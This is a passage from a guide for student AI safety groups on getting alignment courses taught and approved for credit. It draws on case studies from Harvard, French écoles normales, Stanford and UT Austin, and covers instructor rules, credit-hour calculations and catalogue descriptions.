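Barak taught CS 2881R again in autumn 2026 and covered the wider effects of AI earlier in the syllabus. The session on AI systems that help build their successors moved from sixth to fourth, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as guests. Economics moved from ninth to fifth, with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones replacing OpenAI's chief economist, the scheduled guest in 2025. Nicholas Carlini, who had spoken on attacks against AI models in 2025, returned to discuss what AI can do in cybersecurity. Small teams of students publish notes on each lecture, collected in Windows on Theory's *ML Theory seminar*. The note-takers include second-year undergraduates and students taking a joint engineering and business degree.

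The teaching staff grew from four to seven, three of whom have undergraduate email addresses on the 2026 course page. One of them is Natalia Siwek, who took the class in 2025 as a third-year student and helped write up its first session. Ege Çakar, who summarised the third lecture that year, also became a teaching fellow. Homework Zero was still required for entry. The programme listed Rinberg as a returning speaker on 3 December.

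Some of the second year's staff had thus trained by taking the course in the first year. A professor starting a new course has no former students to recruit, but people who have led a reading group for a year are a reasonable substitute. Organisers who want to pay undergraduates as assistants should first check whether the department allows it.

### Did students bring the Harvard course about?

Students clearly wanted to take CS 2881R and made up some of its staff in its second year, but there is much less evidence that the course exists because of them.

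The order of events is consistent with student influence. The Harvard and MIT groups expanded in autumn 2022. In spring 2023 Barak gave a three-hour lecture on AI safety in his deep learning course, which he wrote up in *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023). The full course followed in autumn 2025. The groups had been advertising to students in advanced computer science classes, so some of Barak's students had probably heard of them, and he may have too.

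But Barak's own accounts don't mention a request from students. In *Thoughts on AI safety* he credits one researcher with pointing out a risk to him and takes an argument about checking AI output from another researcher's talk. In *Call for suggestions* he explains at some length what he hopes to cover and learn. He therefore had several natural opportunities to mention a student campaign. By 2025 he was also working on alignment at OpenAI, which gave him a strong reason to teach the subject regardless of what students wanted.

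The student group doesn't claim credit either. In late 2022 its organisers planned better research programmes, office space at MIT and shared materials for other universities, but their stated plans didn't include an official course. Jay Chooi, who was helping to run Harvard's group in 2025, joined the course as an ordinary student. In a post written with colleagues, Chooi gave Barak's expertise and "refreshing takes" on AI safety as reasons for enrolling.

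Chooi therefore links the group to the course, but this link doesn't show where the course came from. Siwek did go on to teach, but became interested in alignment through a book and didn't mention the student group. Barak also dislikes teaching from other people's material, so he probably didn't borrow the students' syllabus. Conversion at Harvard is unproven, and the course would probably have appeared without the group. That assessment would change if an email from 2024 or 2025 showed that students asked Barak for a course, or if he said their interest prompted it.

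The Harvard case is useful to organisers elsewhere mainly as a guide to the work involved once a professor has agreed. It doesn't prove that a large student group will eventually produce a course, because Barak already had the interest, the contacts and probably a suitable teaching slot.

### Making the request

The best person to approach is a professor who already runs a topics seminar and whose research touches on something the group reads. It also helps if the professor has given a lecture on AI safety, as Barak had. Any doctoral students in the group can say whether their supervisors might be interested and how much those supervisors are teaching that year.

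The organisers should ask a professor about a year before the course would start, because a professor who first hears of the idea after the department has settled the next year's teaching may have no room for it. When Barak published his introduction to CS 2881R on 21 July 2025, about six weeks before he taught the first class on 4 September, he had already decided to teach the course.

They should ask for one course, for one term, as part of the professor's normal teaching. A request for a permanent course or a new programme forces the professor to think about committees before deciding whether the subject appeals. The message should be short enough to read on a phone. With invented details, it might run like this:

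> Dear Professor Lindqvist,
>
> Would you consider making AI alignment the subject of your topics seminar next autumn? We run the university's AI safety reading group. Last year 64 people applied, 30 joined and 19 were still coming in the final week. Eleven of them then replicated a published experiment in their own time. Your work on learning from unreliable labels is close to several of the papers they liked best. You would set the syllabus. Two doctoral students, Amara Diallo and Tom Reyes, could each work eight hours a week as teaching assistants if the department appoints them. We attach notes on the readings we have tried and one assignment we have tested, which costs about $30 per group. Could we meet for twenty minutes before the department settles next year's teaching in December?

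The attachments should fit on a few pages. The professor needs the attendance figures, the notes on readings, the tested assignment with its marking scheme, and a rough budget. It is enough to suggest two or three speakers, with a topic for each and some sign that they would come. A long reading list or an essay on why AI risk matters will probably make the course look like more work.

If a professor says no, the organisers should ask why before they suggest anything smaller. A professor with no free teaching slot might give a guest lecture to the group, or let a doctoral student from the group give one in an existing class. A professor who is unsure of the subject might try a two- or three-week module in a machine learning course, using the assignment the students have already tested. A professor who likes the students' syllabus but doesn't want to teach it could become the faculty sponsor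 of a student-taught course, if the university allows one.

Giving a guest lecture or teaching a module may also lead a professor to teach a full course later. Barak gave a three-hour lecture almost two and a half years before his full course. The lecture required him to organise his thoughts on the subject and let him see how a class responded, though nothing shows that it led to the course. After a guest lecture or module, the organisers can send the professor the attendance figures and a few student comments, then ask again about a full course before the department next plans its teaching.

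## Placing a student-founded group's own teacher in a department

If no professor will teach the course, a department can still offer it for credit under its own course number and have someone else teach it. The teacher might be a member of the group, a specialist from outside the university, a doctoral student, or a postdoctoral researcher, who has finished a doctorate and works on a fixed-term contract. A professor or programme director still has to back the appointment and step in if something goes wrong, but that takes much less time than preparing a new course.

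In France, the non-profit EffiSciences placed its own teacher in three programmes within about a year and a half of its founding. Stanford also had people in temporary posts teach courses on AI safety and AI governance, but it drew them from its own researchers rather than from its student group.

### The Turing Seminar

EffiSciences began in January 2022 and works on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and four employees, according to a report on its first year of AI safety work by three members, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet. Its for-credit course, the Turing Seminar, ran at ENS Ulm, in Paris, and ENS Paris-Saclay, just outside the city. The écoles normales supérieures (ENS) are small, very selective French schools that train researchers. The seminar also ran in the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning that sends many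 of its graduates into AI research.

The course had ten two-hour sessions, and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, the main teacher, made about a thousand slides for it. The organisers started from AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online curriculum that student groups in the United States were then using, and added material on interpretability. The course opened with a summary of what the best AI systems could do, then covered how such systems might become dangerous, and ended with methods for studying the inside of image and language models. The organisers found that a course for credit still had to be very interactive, so they put exercises at the end of each part and broke up some sessions with ten-minute discussions.

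Dana and colleagues don't describe the negotiations with the schools. They advise any group with someone able to teach to send "a couple of emails" asking about a course or seminar. Their own group succeeded and had a teacher ready to start, so this first step may be harder for others than the advice suggests.

EffiSciences also got its material into courses that other people taught. It worked with researchers on a final exam about AI safety for a course the researchers taught. At the Collège de France, a public research institution in Paris, it ran a two-month online hackathon that was part of the assignment for an AI course. Neither required a new course number, and a group that can't yet place a teacher could try something similar.

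It is hard to establish how much of this ENS students did. Dana and colleagues give the founding date but don't name the founders or say where they studied. Siméon Campos was one of the founders, but the group's published accounts don't record whether Campos was a student then. Students probably had a large part in the group, since it was a volunteer group that worked mostly inside these schools. By mid-2023, about 15 people were coming to its weekly meeting at ENS Ulm for a talk, a discussion and an afternoon or evening of work together. Two people who had taken the seminar were due to teach it the following year, which is the clearest sign of student involvement in the teaching.

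### Results of the first year

Forty students attended the three courses, or about 13 per course. Besides the two future teachers, the organisers counted five who were looking for further training. All the figures for the French programmes come from the organisers, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked them.

The organisers concluded that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people". Five of the students who attended, or one in eight, wanted further training. The organisers' most successful programme was ML4Good, a ten-day residential bootcamp. Across two camps, they counted 16 of 36 participants (44 per cent) as highly involved in AI safety afterwards.

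This comparison probably exaggerates the bootcamp's advantage. People who give up ten days to study a subject are already keen on it, while some of the seminar's students may have needed the credit. The bootcamp also offered far more teaching. Participants spent about seven hours a day on technical work at the beginning, so they passed the seminar's 20 hours on the third day. "Highly involved" is also a broad category. The organisers estimated that the two camps added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people to the field, which is less than half a full-time job for each of the 16.

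The camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €2,000 for every person who became highly involved. The report gives no cost for the seminar, but the group also condensed its ten sessions into a less technical training day. It held three of these days for 45 students in all and spent about €100 on food for each day. Credit therefore did not increase the size of the audience. If a group only wants to introduce people to the subject, a free Saturday event may reach as many of them with much less negotiation.

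The results were weak partly because many of the best students were looking for internships in France and couldn't find any in AI safety. Students can become interested in the subject through a course but may still leave it a few months later, when they have to choose a placement. Organisers elsewhere should find out what opportunities their students have after the course before judging it by how many enter the field.

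Dana and colleagues still thought the seminar was worth running because it gave them credibility with the universities and would make later collaboration easier. Some later events support this. More than a year later, the same circle of people was still teaching at the same schools and was preparing an open online course with ENS Paris-Saclay. But French universities were becoming more interested in AI for many other reasons, so the seminar may be only part of the explanation.

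### The French Center for AI Safety

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) opened in March 2024. It evidently grew out of EffiSciences, since it counted the ML4Good bootcamps and the university courses as its own early work in an announcement late that year. It then had eight employees and three freelancers, and was also advising the French government and testing the safeguards that companies put around language models. Campos is one of its advisers.

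CeSIA was then offering courses for credit at ENS Ulm and in the MVA programme at Paris-Saclay. It described this as the only accredited university teaching in France on the safety of general-purpose AI, and suggested that it might have been the first in continental Europe since 2022. The three courses of the first year had apparently become two, though the organisers may only have counted them differently, since the MVA belongs to ENS Paris-Saclay.

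CeSIA was also adapting the course's teaching material into a textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. One donor, Ryan Kidd, gave most of the money for it through Manifund, a website for small grants. CeSIA has put recordings of the lectures online in French. A new teacher could prepare from the book and the recordings without having met Ségerie, which would have been much harder with a thousand slides alone. The schools would still need a lecturer, though, and CeSIA pays its staff from private foundation grants. If those grants stopped, the schools would have to pay for the lecturer or find one themselves.

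It is unconfirmed whether the course is running in 2026–27. CeSIA's online directory lists a master's course that is probably this one, but a directory entry can stay online long after the last class. It is also unclear who is responsible for the course now. Ségerie is the only teacher the organisers have named, in 2023, and they have never publicly named the professor who was responsible for it at each school. The schools' course lists for 2026–27 would settle both questions.

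France is probably a case of conversion by the test set out earlier. Both the teacher and the material came from EffiSciences, which wrote in 2023 that nobody else in France had taught academic courses on these risks. A statement from one of the schools would strengthen the case, as would proof that students founded the group. The case is also unusual because there is no record of a student-taught version at the ENS. EffiSciences seems to have gone directly from an online curriculum to a course for credit.

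### Stanford's temporary teachers

Max Lamparth finished a doctorate in physics-related research at the Technical University of Munich in August 2023 and was teaching Introduction to AI Safety at Stanford the following spring. The table shows what happened to that course and to another, Introduction to AI Governance. Its sources are Stanford's published teaching record for Lamparth, the university's *Course Schedule* for winter 2026–27, and a staff page of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

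| Academic year | Lamparth's post | Introduction to AI Safety | Introduction to AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Postdoctoral fellow | Spring, as CS 120 and STS 10 | None |
| 2024–25 | Postdoctoral fellow | Autumn, as CS 120 | Winter, as CS 134 and STS 14 |
| 2025–26 | Research fellow at Hoover | Autumn, as CS 120 | Not among Lamparth's courses |
| 2026–27 | Research fellow at Hoover | No confirmed run | Absent from the computer science schedule for winter |

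Paul Edwards, one of Lamparth's faculty advisers, directed Stanford's programme in science, technology and society (STS), which may explain why the first safety course had an STS number as well as a computer science one. A postdoc whose adviser runs a teaching programme has an obvious place to propose a course. An organiser at another university could look for a temporary researcher who wants to teach and whose supervisor has some say over a programme's courses.

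Stanford University's governance course had two primary and two secondary instructors in winter 2025. Lamparth and Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate in computer science, gave all the lectures. Reuel taught students about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI while helping to lead its drafting. The other two instructors were Edwards and Sanmi Koyejo, an assistant professor of computer science. Neither appears on the lecture schedule, but Koyejo was the contact for students with concerns about how the class treated them. The computer scientist Clark Barrett had the same role in CS 120.

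The teachers had considerable freedom. Students in the governance course could write a two-page paper each week or one long paper at the end, and anyone who did both received the higher grade. In the fourth week Reuel taught a case study of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had just alarmed American technology investors. The safety course changed from year to year. Stanford University's schedule shows that in autumn 2024 Lamparth spent separate sessions on two approaches to interpretability and another on the trouble with treating AI systems as if they were human. A year later the course had one session on interpretability and new material on mental health and on formal methods for checking software.

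### Was there a student course before CS 120?

Gabriel Mukobi's credited student seminar came before CS 120, and its course number would be useful evidence of a link between them. Stanford adds SI to the numbers of student-initiated courses, so a seminar called STS 10SI would look like the direct predecessor of STS 10, the other number of Lamparth's first safety course. No public record of an STS 10SI has been found. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* includes STS 10 and STS 14 but no student version of either. The initiative would have had little reason to include one, though, because it lists classes taught by its own professors and postdocs and some others it recommends. The university's class schedules for 2022–23 would be a better place to look. Even a matching number would be only a strong hint, because a programme can reuse a number for an unrelated course.

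The personal links are better documented. Lamparth held a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which began in May 2020 as a collaboration between professors and students, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Mukobi, who founded the student group Stanford AI Alignment, graduated in June 2023 and stayed at the university for a master's degree, the Anchorage Daily News reported at the time. In 2023, a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, accepted a paper Mukobi wrote with Lamparth and Reuel. Mukobi therefore knew both future teachers before either official course began.

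These links make it more plausible that the students had some influence. For example, Mukobi could have told Lamparth which readings had worked. But people who write a research paper together don't necessarily discuss teaching, and neither Lamparth nor the professors have publicly credited the student seminar, so the students' influence at Stanford remains unproven.

### What is left of the Stanford courses

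Lamparth's last recorded teaching of CS 120 was in autumn 2025. On 25 November 2026, when a new autumn class would have been nearly over, the Stanford course website still had the 2025 schedule. The course has probably skipped a year, though it may have run without the website being updated. Its absence from the winter schedule means little, because Lamparth had never taught it in winter.

The governance course more clearly seems to have ended. It ran in winter 2025, but it does not appear in Lamparth's teaching for the next year or in the computer science schedule for winter 2026–27. Somebody else may have taught it in winter 2026, or the STS programme may still offer it on its own. Lamparth's interests may also have changed, since he taught a new class, AI as Technology Accelerator, in spring 2026. He was still a Hoover fellow in August 2026, so the courses became uncertain while he was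 still at the university.

Some of the expertise carried over to a larger class on the law and policy of AI, which Reuel joined Koyejo and two other professors in teaching. The syllabus by Persily, Reich and colleagues lists the class under course numbers in law, computer science, communication and political science. Stanford University's *Course Schedule* for autumn 2025 lists it under Koyejo and Reuel. The class covers many of the same topics as the governance course, including European and American rules, and three professors can share responsibility for it if Reuel leaves. A temporary teacher may do more for a subject's future by joining a course like this than by running a separate one alone.

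Stanford would still teach alignment without CS 120. Its department of management science and engineering has offered a course on aligning superintelligence, with guest lectures by alignment researchers, according to Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*. The department's *MS&E 318* includes methods for aligning language models, but requires a graduate-level background in optimisation. CS 120 was for people with much less preparation. Its first version didn't require knowledge of machine learning, though some knowledge of it helped. If CS 120 disappears, beginners, whom reading groups usually serve, will lose the most.

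### A possible case at Santa Barbara

Galen Pogoncheff taught AI Alignment at UC Santa Barbara in winter 2026. The College of Creative Studies, a small college within the university, listed the course under its computing major as CMPTGCS 130A. It met twice a week for 75 minutes. This could be a case of a doctoral student teaching under a college's own course number, which would interest groups that include doctoral students.

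However, the college's listing does not include Pogoncheff's position, and there is no documented connection to a student group. For now, the course is evidence that a college listed alignment as a separate subject. It would be a good example for organisers if the college confirmed that Pogoncheff was a doctoral student and said who proposed the course.

### Speed against permanence

The main attraction of this route is its speed. Lamparth was teaching at Stanford about eight months after finishing a doctorate, and the governance course followed within a year. At Harvard, almost two and a half years passed between Boaz Barak's first lecture on AI safety and a full course. A postdoc or an outside specialist usually has fewer classes to give up than a professor and may want teaching experience for job applications.

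A group's own teacher can also keep the course as the founders designed it. A professor who takes over tends to shape the course around their own research, but Ségerie could keep the threats, the interpretability work and the order of topics that EffiSciences wanted. This suits a group that has spent two years improving a syllabus and doesn't want it turned into a course on fairness or privacy. But the department is then relying on one person's view of a young field, so it should ask a professor to read the syllabus and perhaps some of the students' work.

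The main weakness is that the contract is short. Suppose that a postdoc arrives in September 2027 for two years and first teaches the course in spring 2028. The department settles its teaching for 2029–30 in December 2028, when the postdoc is applying for jobs elsewhere and can't promise to be there. The course runs again in spring 2029 and then ends because nobody is available to teach it, even though the department never decided to close it and the students may have liked it very much.

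Naming a professor as a second instructor doesn't ensure that a course continues after its main teacher leaves. The Stanford governance course had two senior colleagues attached to it and still seems to have stopped after one run. Agreeing to supervise a course is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to write eleven weeks of lectures when the main teacher leaves. The French arrangement was stronger in one respect, because EffiSciences had found two future teachers among its first 40 students.

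Permanent staff can't guarantee a course either. Swarthmore College's computer science department publishes a tentative two-year plan and warns that its courses "will depend on hiring, student interest, and other staffing considerations". But a professor who teaches a course in their own research area will often be there to teach the course again. Scott Niekum's alignment course at UMass Amherst, for example, was due to run in both spring and autumn 2026. According to UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, Niekum encourages students to connect their projects with their existing research, so the course can also contribute to the department's research.

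A group should probably choose this route if its candidate has at least two years left at the university and meets the rules on who may teach, which vary by university. If the only suitable person leaves next summer, a credited student-taught course with a faculty sponsor takes less work and loses little. A specialist from a non-profit can stay longer than a postdoc, as CeSIA's teachers apparently have, as long as the non-profit keeps its funding.

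The best time to look for a permanent teacher is while the temporary one is still there. The group can ask the supervising professor to give two or three of the lectures in the first year and a few more in the second, so that taking over the rest is less work. The temporary teacher should record the lectures and leave the slides, assignments and marking schemes with the department for a successor. Before the first class, the organisers should ask the department when the teacher's contract ends, who pays for the teaching, and which member of the permanent staff will decide whether the course runs again.

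## Getting the course approved and into the catalogue

Once a course has a teacher, it can often start within a year, because many American departments already have a general-purpose course number it can use. A permanent catalogue entry takes longer because people outside the department have to approve it. Students can't submit most of the paperwork themselves, so they need a champion in the department, usually the professor who will teach the course or supervise its teacher. The champion signs the forms, argues for the course in meetings and answers committee questions months later.

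### Starting under a special-topics number

Under Cal Poly's *Special Topic Proposals*, each special topic has its own learning objectives, but it must be taught in the format given in the fixed catalogue description for its course number. A course under a lecture number, for example, must consist of lectures. Anyone proposing a discussion-heavy alignment course should therefore look for a seminar number.

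Approval at this stage is fairly quick. Kenyon College's *Permanent Course Proposal Deadlines* lists two special-topics forms, one from the instructor and one from the chair or director, due by 15 February for the autumn and 20 September for the spring. According to MIT's *Guidelines for Preparing Subject Proposals*, the university-wide Committee on Curricula doesn't review special subjects. MIT's official alignment subject has special numbers, so it didn't need that committee's approval to start.

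Universities differ on how long a course can stay under such a number. MIT limits subjects in its January term to two offerings, after which a department that wants to continue must propose a permanent listing. Kenyon lets a course that misses the deadline for permanent listing run as a special topic, but advises faculty to list anything they intend to teach more than once in the catalogue. The University of Texas at Austin says students can repeat its computer science topics number for credit only when the topic changes. Organisers should ask the registrar about the limit before the first run, because it determines when the permanent proposal is due.

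The first run should also produce evidence for that proposal. MIT departments use student evaluations when they review their classes, according to MIT's *Subject credits and designations*. The champion should keep the enrolment figures from the first and last weeks, the number of students who answered the evaluation, and the department's average rating for comparison. A short note on what the teacher will change next time is also useful, because a committee that reads complaints in the evaluations may otherwise doubt that anyone has considered them.

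### What the committees check

The department decides first. Its committee or chair will usually want to know who would teach the course in three years and what that person would stop teaching. MIT requires the department head's explicit approval and a statement of why the subject is needed. Its 2024–25 guidelines discouraged a lengthy rationale, but the September 2025 revision encourages departments to explain their reasons (MIT, 2025). For an alignment course, the department might write that it teaches students to train models but has no course on testing whether a model pursues the intended goal.

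After leaving the department, a proposal at UC Santa Barbara goes through the college's faculty executive committee and a committee of the academic senate, the body through which University of California faculty control courses, according to the university's *Courses and Instruction*. Reviewers check the description, the academic standard and the number of units. Giving the course a graduate number can add a step. At UC Riverside, the Graduate Council must approve graduate courses before the Committee on Courses reviews them.

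MIT's Committee on Curricula has six elected faculty members and four undergraduates. It checks that the prerequisites suit the level of the subject, that the units match the workload and that someone at MIT is in charge. If the content overlaps with another department's area, the committee expects evidence that the proposers have consulted that department. An alignment course could easily overlap with machine learning, philosophy and political science, so the champion should write early to the departments that teach those subjects and keep the replies. UC Riverside's *FAQ* (2026) asks proposers to explain how a new course differs from existing ones in scope, level, focus or approach, or to give an academic reason for the overlap.

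The university committee's review often takes only a few weeks. Brown University tells departments to expect proposals that need committee review to take four to six weeks after the chair approves them. MIT's committee meets every two weeks from mid-September to May, with at least four meetings in the January term. After the first week of April, however, it doesn't consider proposals for the autumn except in extraordinary circumstances. Missing that deadline by a week can delay a course by a year if it runs only in the autumn.

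European universities commonly approve a course as a module of a particular degree, so the first person to ask is usually whoever runs that degree. Procedures vary so much between countries that these American timings are a poor guide to European ones.

### Who may be the instructor of record

Many universities will let an undergraduate lead discussions but won't put one in charge of a regular course. In the University of California, only "regularly appointed officers of instruction" with suitable titles may have substantial responsibility for a senate-approved course, according to Palazoglu's *Assembly Action on Revisions to Senate Regulation 750* (2025). Professors and lecturers can teach at any level, but people with other instructional titles can teach only lower-division courses unless a committee authorises more. In October 2025 the senate voted 53 to none to add Math Fellows, formerly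 called visiting assistant professors, to those who can teach at any level. Even trained mathematicians needed the right title, so a postdoc hired only for research would probably need a lecturer's appointment.

Accreditors, the outside bodies that certify a university's quality, are another obstacle because they expect the university to show that its teachers are qualified. The Higher Learning Commission (HLC) is one of the largest in the United States, though Berkeley, MIT and UT Austin have other accreditors. Under HLC's *Institutional Policies and Procedures for Determining Faculty Qualifications* (2025), a university can judge teachers by their degrees, progress towards a degree, equivalent experience or a combination of these. Teachers who qualify by degree normally have one at least a level above the courses they teach, which means a master's for most undergraduate courses.

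Most undergraduates can't meet any of these standards. They don't yet have a bachelor's degree, and progress towards one doesn't count as progress towards a master's. Equivalent experience could include research or recognised achievement, but HLC doesn't accept years of classroom teaching on their own, so three years of leading a reading group would not be enough. An undergraduate with published alignment research might qualify, but the department would have to justify this under a written policy that the university applies consistently. HLC's reviewers examine that policy and aren't expected to judge each teacher, so the university's own rules usually determine whether an undergraduate can teach the course.

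HLC's earlier rule, included in a Midwestern Higher Education Compact presentation, identified qualified teachers primarily by their credentials. The current rule gives universities more choice, but they can still set strict thresholds. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Faculty Credential Policy* accepts a relevant master's degree for undergraduate teaching, or any master's degree with at least 18 graduate credits in a relevant discipline. Someone still working towards a degree can qualify on that basis for at most two years. A doctoral student without a master's might therefore teach an alignment course there for two years and then need to qualify another way for a third.

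Students can still do much of the work under a faculty member's authority. MIT's guidelines have the department head appoint a regular faculty member to oversee undergraduates and graduates who help teach undergraduate subjects. Berkeley's student-taught courses, which include one on AI safety, have a professor as instructor of record. According to the university's form for these courses, this professor approves the syllabus, supervises the students who teach, awards the final grades and deals with complaints. Professors have the same obligation for these courses as for their own. They need the dean's approval to supervise more than one pass/fail undergraduate course in a term, apart from individual study or research, so a willing professor may already be committed to another course.

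First-time student teachers at Berkeley must attend a training workshop. They can't enrol in the course they teach, but can ask the department for separate independent-study credit. University of California rules also bar an organiser from taking the official course while working as its teaching assistant. Some campuses also check assistants' credentials. UC Davis' *Advice to Divisional Chair Jeffrey Gibeling* (2001) assigned this review to the senate's course committee.

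### Turning an eight-week reading group into a semester course

Most reading groups involve too little work for normal academic credit. Berkeley requires at least 45 hours of work for one unit, including time in class, while one MIT unit represents about 14 hours. At European universities, one credit under the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS) usually represents 25 to 30 hours.

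Suppose a group meets for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and members read for two hours before each meeting. The table shows how the organisers could expand the group into a small student-taught course and then an official one. The official version has 14 teaching weeks because Berkeley doesn't schedule regular classes in the fifteenth week of its semester.

| Work per student | Reading group, 8 weeks | Student-taught course, 12 weeks | Official course, 14 weeks |
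|---|---|---|---|
| Class meetings | 8 × 1.5 = 12 hours | 12 × 1.5 = 18 hours | 14 × 3 = 42 hours |
| Reading | 8 × 2 = 16 hours | 12 × 1.25 = 15 hours | 14 × 2 = 28 hours |
| Written responses | None | None | 10 × 1 = 10 hours |
| Coding assignments | None | None | 3 × 7 = 21 hours |
| Revision for quizzes | None | None | 2 × 3 = 6 hours |
| Project | None | 12 hours | 28 hours |
| **Total** | **28 hours** | **45 hours** | **135 hours** |
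| Berkeley units | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| MIT units | 2 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| ECTS credits | 0.9–1.1 | 1.5–1.8 | 4.5–5.4 |

MIT's undergraduate subjects normally carry a multiple of three units, so the teacher could cut nine hours to make a 9-unit subject or add 33 to make a 12-unit one. A European department could offer the course as it stands for five credits. Matching the six credits of Tübingen's AI safety course would take another 15 to 45 hours, and the project is the most sensible place for them.

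The official course requires nearly five times as much work as the reading group but runs only six weeks longer, so adding topics alone won't fill it. The first two weeks could cover the necessary machine learning, and the next eight could cover the group's eight topics. Students could then spend two weeks reproducing a published experiment and the last two presenting projects. With two 90-minute classes a week, the teacher can explain a method in one and keep the other for the discussion that made the group popular.

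Learning outcomes need to describe something a teacher can mark. A committee can't tell from "understand deceptive AI" what students will do, though that wording might be enough for a reading group. A better version would be "explain two reasons why a model might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and design an experiment to tell them apart". An outcome on human feedback might be "train a small model on people's preferences and identify a case where it learns the wrong thing".

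A reading group can admit anyone and help the people who struggle, but a graded course has to tell students what they need to know beforehand. MIT wants prerequisites listed by subject number wherever possible. For the course in the table, one programming course and one probability course would probably be enough. If the department also requires machine learning, the course can use its first two weeks for something else, but it loses many of the beginners the reading group used to teach.

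For an official course with letter grades, the teacher might give 10 per cent of the marks for written responses, 30 for coding, 20 for quizzes and 40 for the project. The marking scheme should reward the quality of an argument regardless of its conclusion, so that a student who doubts the risks can earn full marks. Even in Berkeley's pass/fail student-taught courses, students must do assigned reading and complete a paper or project to earn credit.

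Proposers at Berkeley enter the hours for each activity on a worksheet, and under its instructions the syllabus should support those hours. UC Riverside lists unclear workload, missing weekly schedules and mismatches between the syllabus and the form among its common reasons for returning a proposal. Anyone who changes the length of the project should therefore update the syllabus, the form and the unit calculation together.

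### Writing a catalogue description that lasts

A course's catalogue entry is harder to change than its syllabus, which can change every year, as Harvard's has. At MIT, the Committee on Curricula reviews substantial revisions as well as new subjects, and a department must explain why it needs to change an existing subject. The catalogue description should therefore cover the field's lasting problems and leave current models, techniques and guest speakers to the syllabus.

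The length allowed varies widely. UMass Boston's *WISER course description style guide* suggests 50 to 150 words, while SIUE's *Guidelines for the Standardization of Catalog Course Descriptions*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, sets a limit of 25. MIT wants descriptions that employers and other universities can understand, in an informative rather than promotional tone. An alignment course might use this one, which has 54 words:

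> This course covers methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Topics change with the research and may include learning from human feedback, evaluating and interpreting trained models, supervising systems whose work is hard to check, and the limits of current methods. Students replicate published experiments and complete a written research project.

A teacher could replace every reading in the course without changing this description. A 25-word version would also work:

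> This course covers methods for making AI systems pursue intended goals, including learning from human feedback, interpreting trained models and supervising systems whose work is hard to check.

Neither version mentions extinction or a particular company, though a teacher could cover both. But a description can also be too broad. If it lists only "issues in modern AI", a later teacher could make the course about copyright and productivity software without asking the committee. Naming the central problem in the first sentence makes that harder.

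The title needs the same care, because MIT warns that its committees are likely to reject vague ones. It considers "Energy" too vague and "A Philosophical History of Energy" better. Titles longer than 30 characters also need a shortened form for student transcripts. "Introduction to AI Alignment" fits within that limit at 28 characters and is more specific than "AI and the Future".

### How a dean's request shortened the process in Texas

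In the summer of 2023, only six weeks before the autumn semester, the dean of natural sciences at UT Austin asked for a new AI course for people without a technical background. The one-credit course, The Essentials of AI for Life and Society, began in the week of 21 August, according to UT Austin. It was a general introduction to AI, with one of its 14 weekly lectures on alignment and existential threats. There is no sign that it grew out of a student-taught course.

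Texas already had a lot of support for its course. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, by Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, describes a team of three computer science professors, a project manager and specialists in course design and assessment. A research programme on the social effects of AI, set up in 2019, supported the professors, and the college's education centre already knew how to get a course through the university's systems. The course ran under the existing number for computer science topics, so it didn't need a new catalogue entry.

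The team kept the workload light. Attendance counted for 30 per cent of the grade, short quizzes for 40 and weekly written reflections for 30, and the teachers were happy for every student to earn an A. Of the 788 people who signed up, only 132 were undergraduates taking the course for credit. Live attendance peaked at 387 in the first week and later fell to 170, though people could also watch recordings. Students rated the course 4.23 out of 5, compared with a college average of 4.00.

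The feedback helped the team design a three-credit version for autumn 2024. Participants had found some of the readings too mathematical, so staff from outside computer science reviewed them, and the team replaced several journal papers with blogs and news articles. The team also added weekly online modules, discussions, practical assignments and a substantial piece of writing on the ethics of AI, which allowed the course to meet one of the university's ethics requirements. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025) describes a "flipped" format for this version, in which students study the lecture material before class. Only students could take it, because the team had struggled to satisfy both them and the hundreds of staff and others who had sat in.

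According to UT Austin's *Vignettes of AI*, the larger course ran again in autumn 2025, now under its own permanent number. UT Austin's catalogue entry describes the content in one sentence, with no technology more specific than AI. Under the same entry, students cannot count both the new course and either of its earlier versions towards a degree.

The dean's request got the course into classrooms in six weeks, but getting a permanent number took two more years. Part of that time went into tripling the credit, so a course that starts at full credit might get its number faster. Students can't count on such a request, but if a dean makes one, a group with a tested syllabus and a willing professor could offer a week or two on alignment, which would be much easier to add in six weeks than a whole course.

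### A sample calendar

The calendar below is for a hypothetical American university with semesters. It uses Kenyon's special-topics deadline, Brown's review time and MIT's April cut-off. It assumes a professor agrees when first asked and the course runs only in the autumn.

| Date | Step | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | The organisers ask a professor to teach and champion the course | The professor is on leave the following year |
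| December 2027 | The department settles its 2028–29 teaching | No teaching slot is free |
| 15 February 2028 | The professor and the chair submit the special-topics forms | One of the two forms is missing |
| September–December 2028 | The course runs for the first time, and students evaluate it | Too few students enrol |
| January 2029 | The professor finishes the permanent proposal and adds the evaluation results | A department with overlapping courses hasn't replied |
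| 16 February 2029 | The department approves the proposal | Colleagues want to see a second run first |
| Late February–30 March 2029 | The university committee reviews it | The hours in the syllabus don't match the units on the form |
| 6 April 2029 | Last day for autumn proposals | The committee has returned the proposal and the corrections are late |
| September 2029 | The course runs under its own number | The department has nobody to teach it |

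The process takes two years, even though the university committee has the proposal for only about six weeks. Much of the rest is waiting for the next planning round or the next autumn. The professor can save time by drafting the proposal and writing to other departments in November 2028, while the course is still running. In January, only the evaluation results would be missing.

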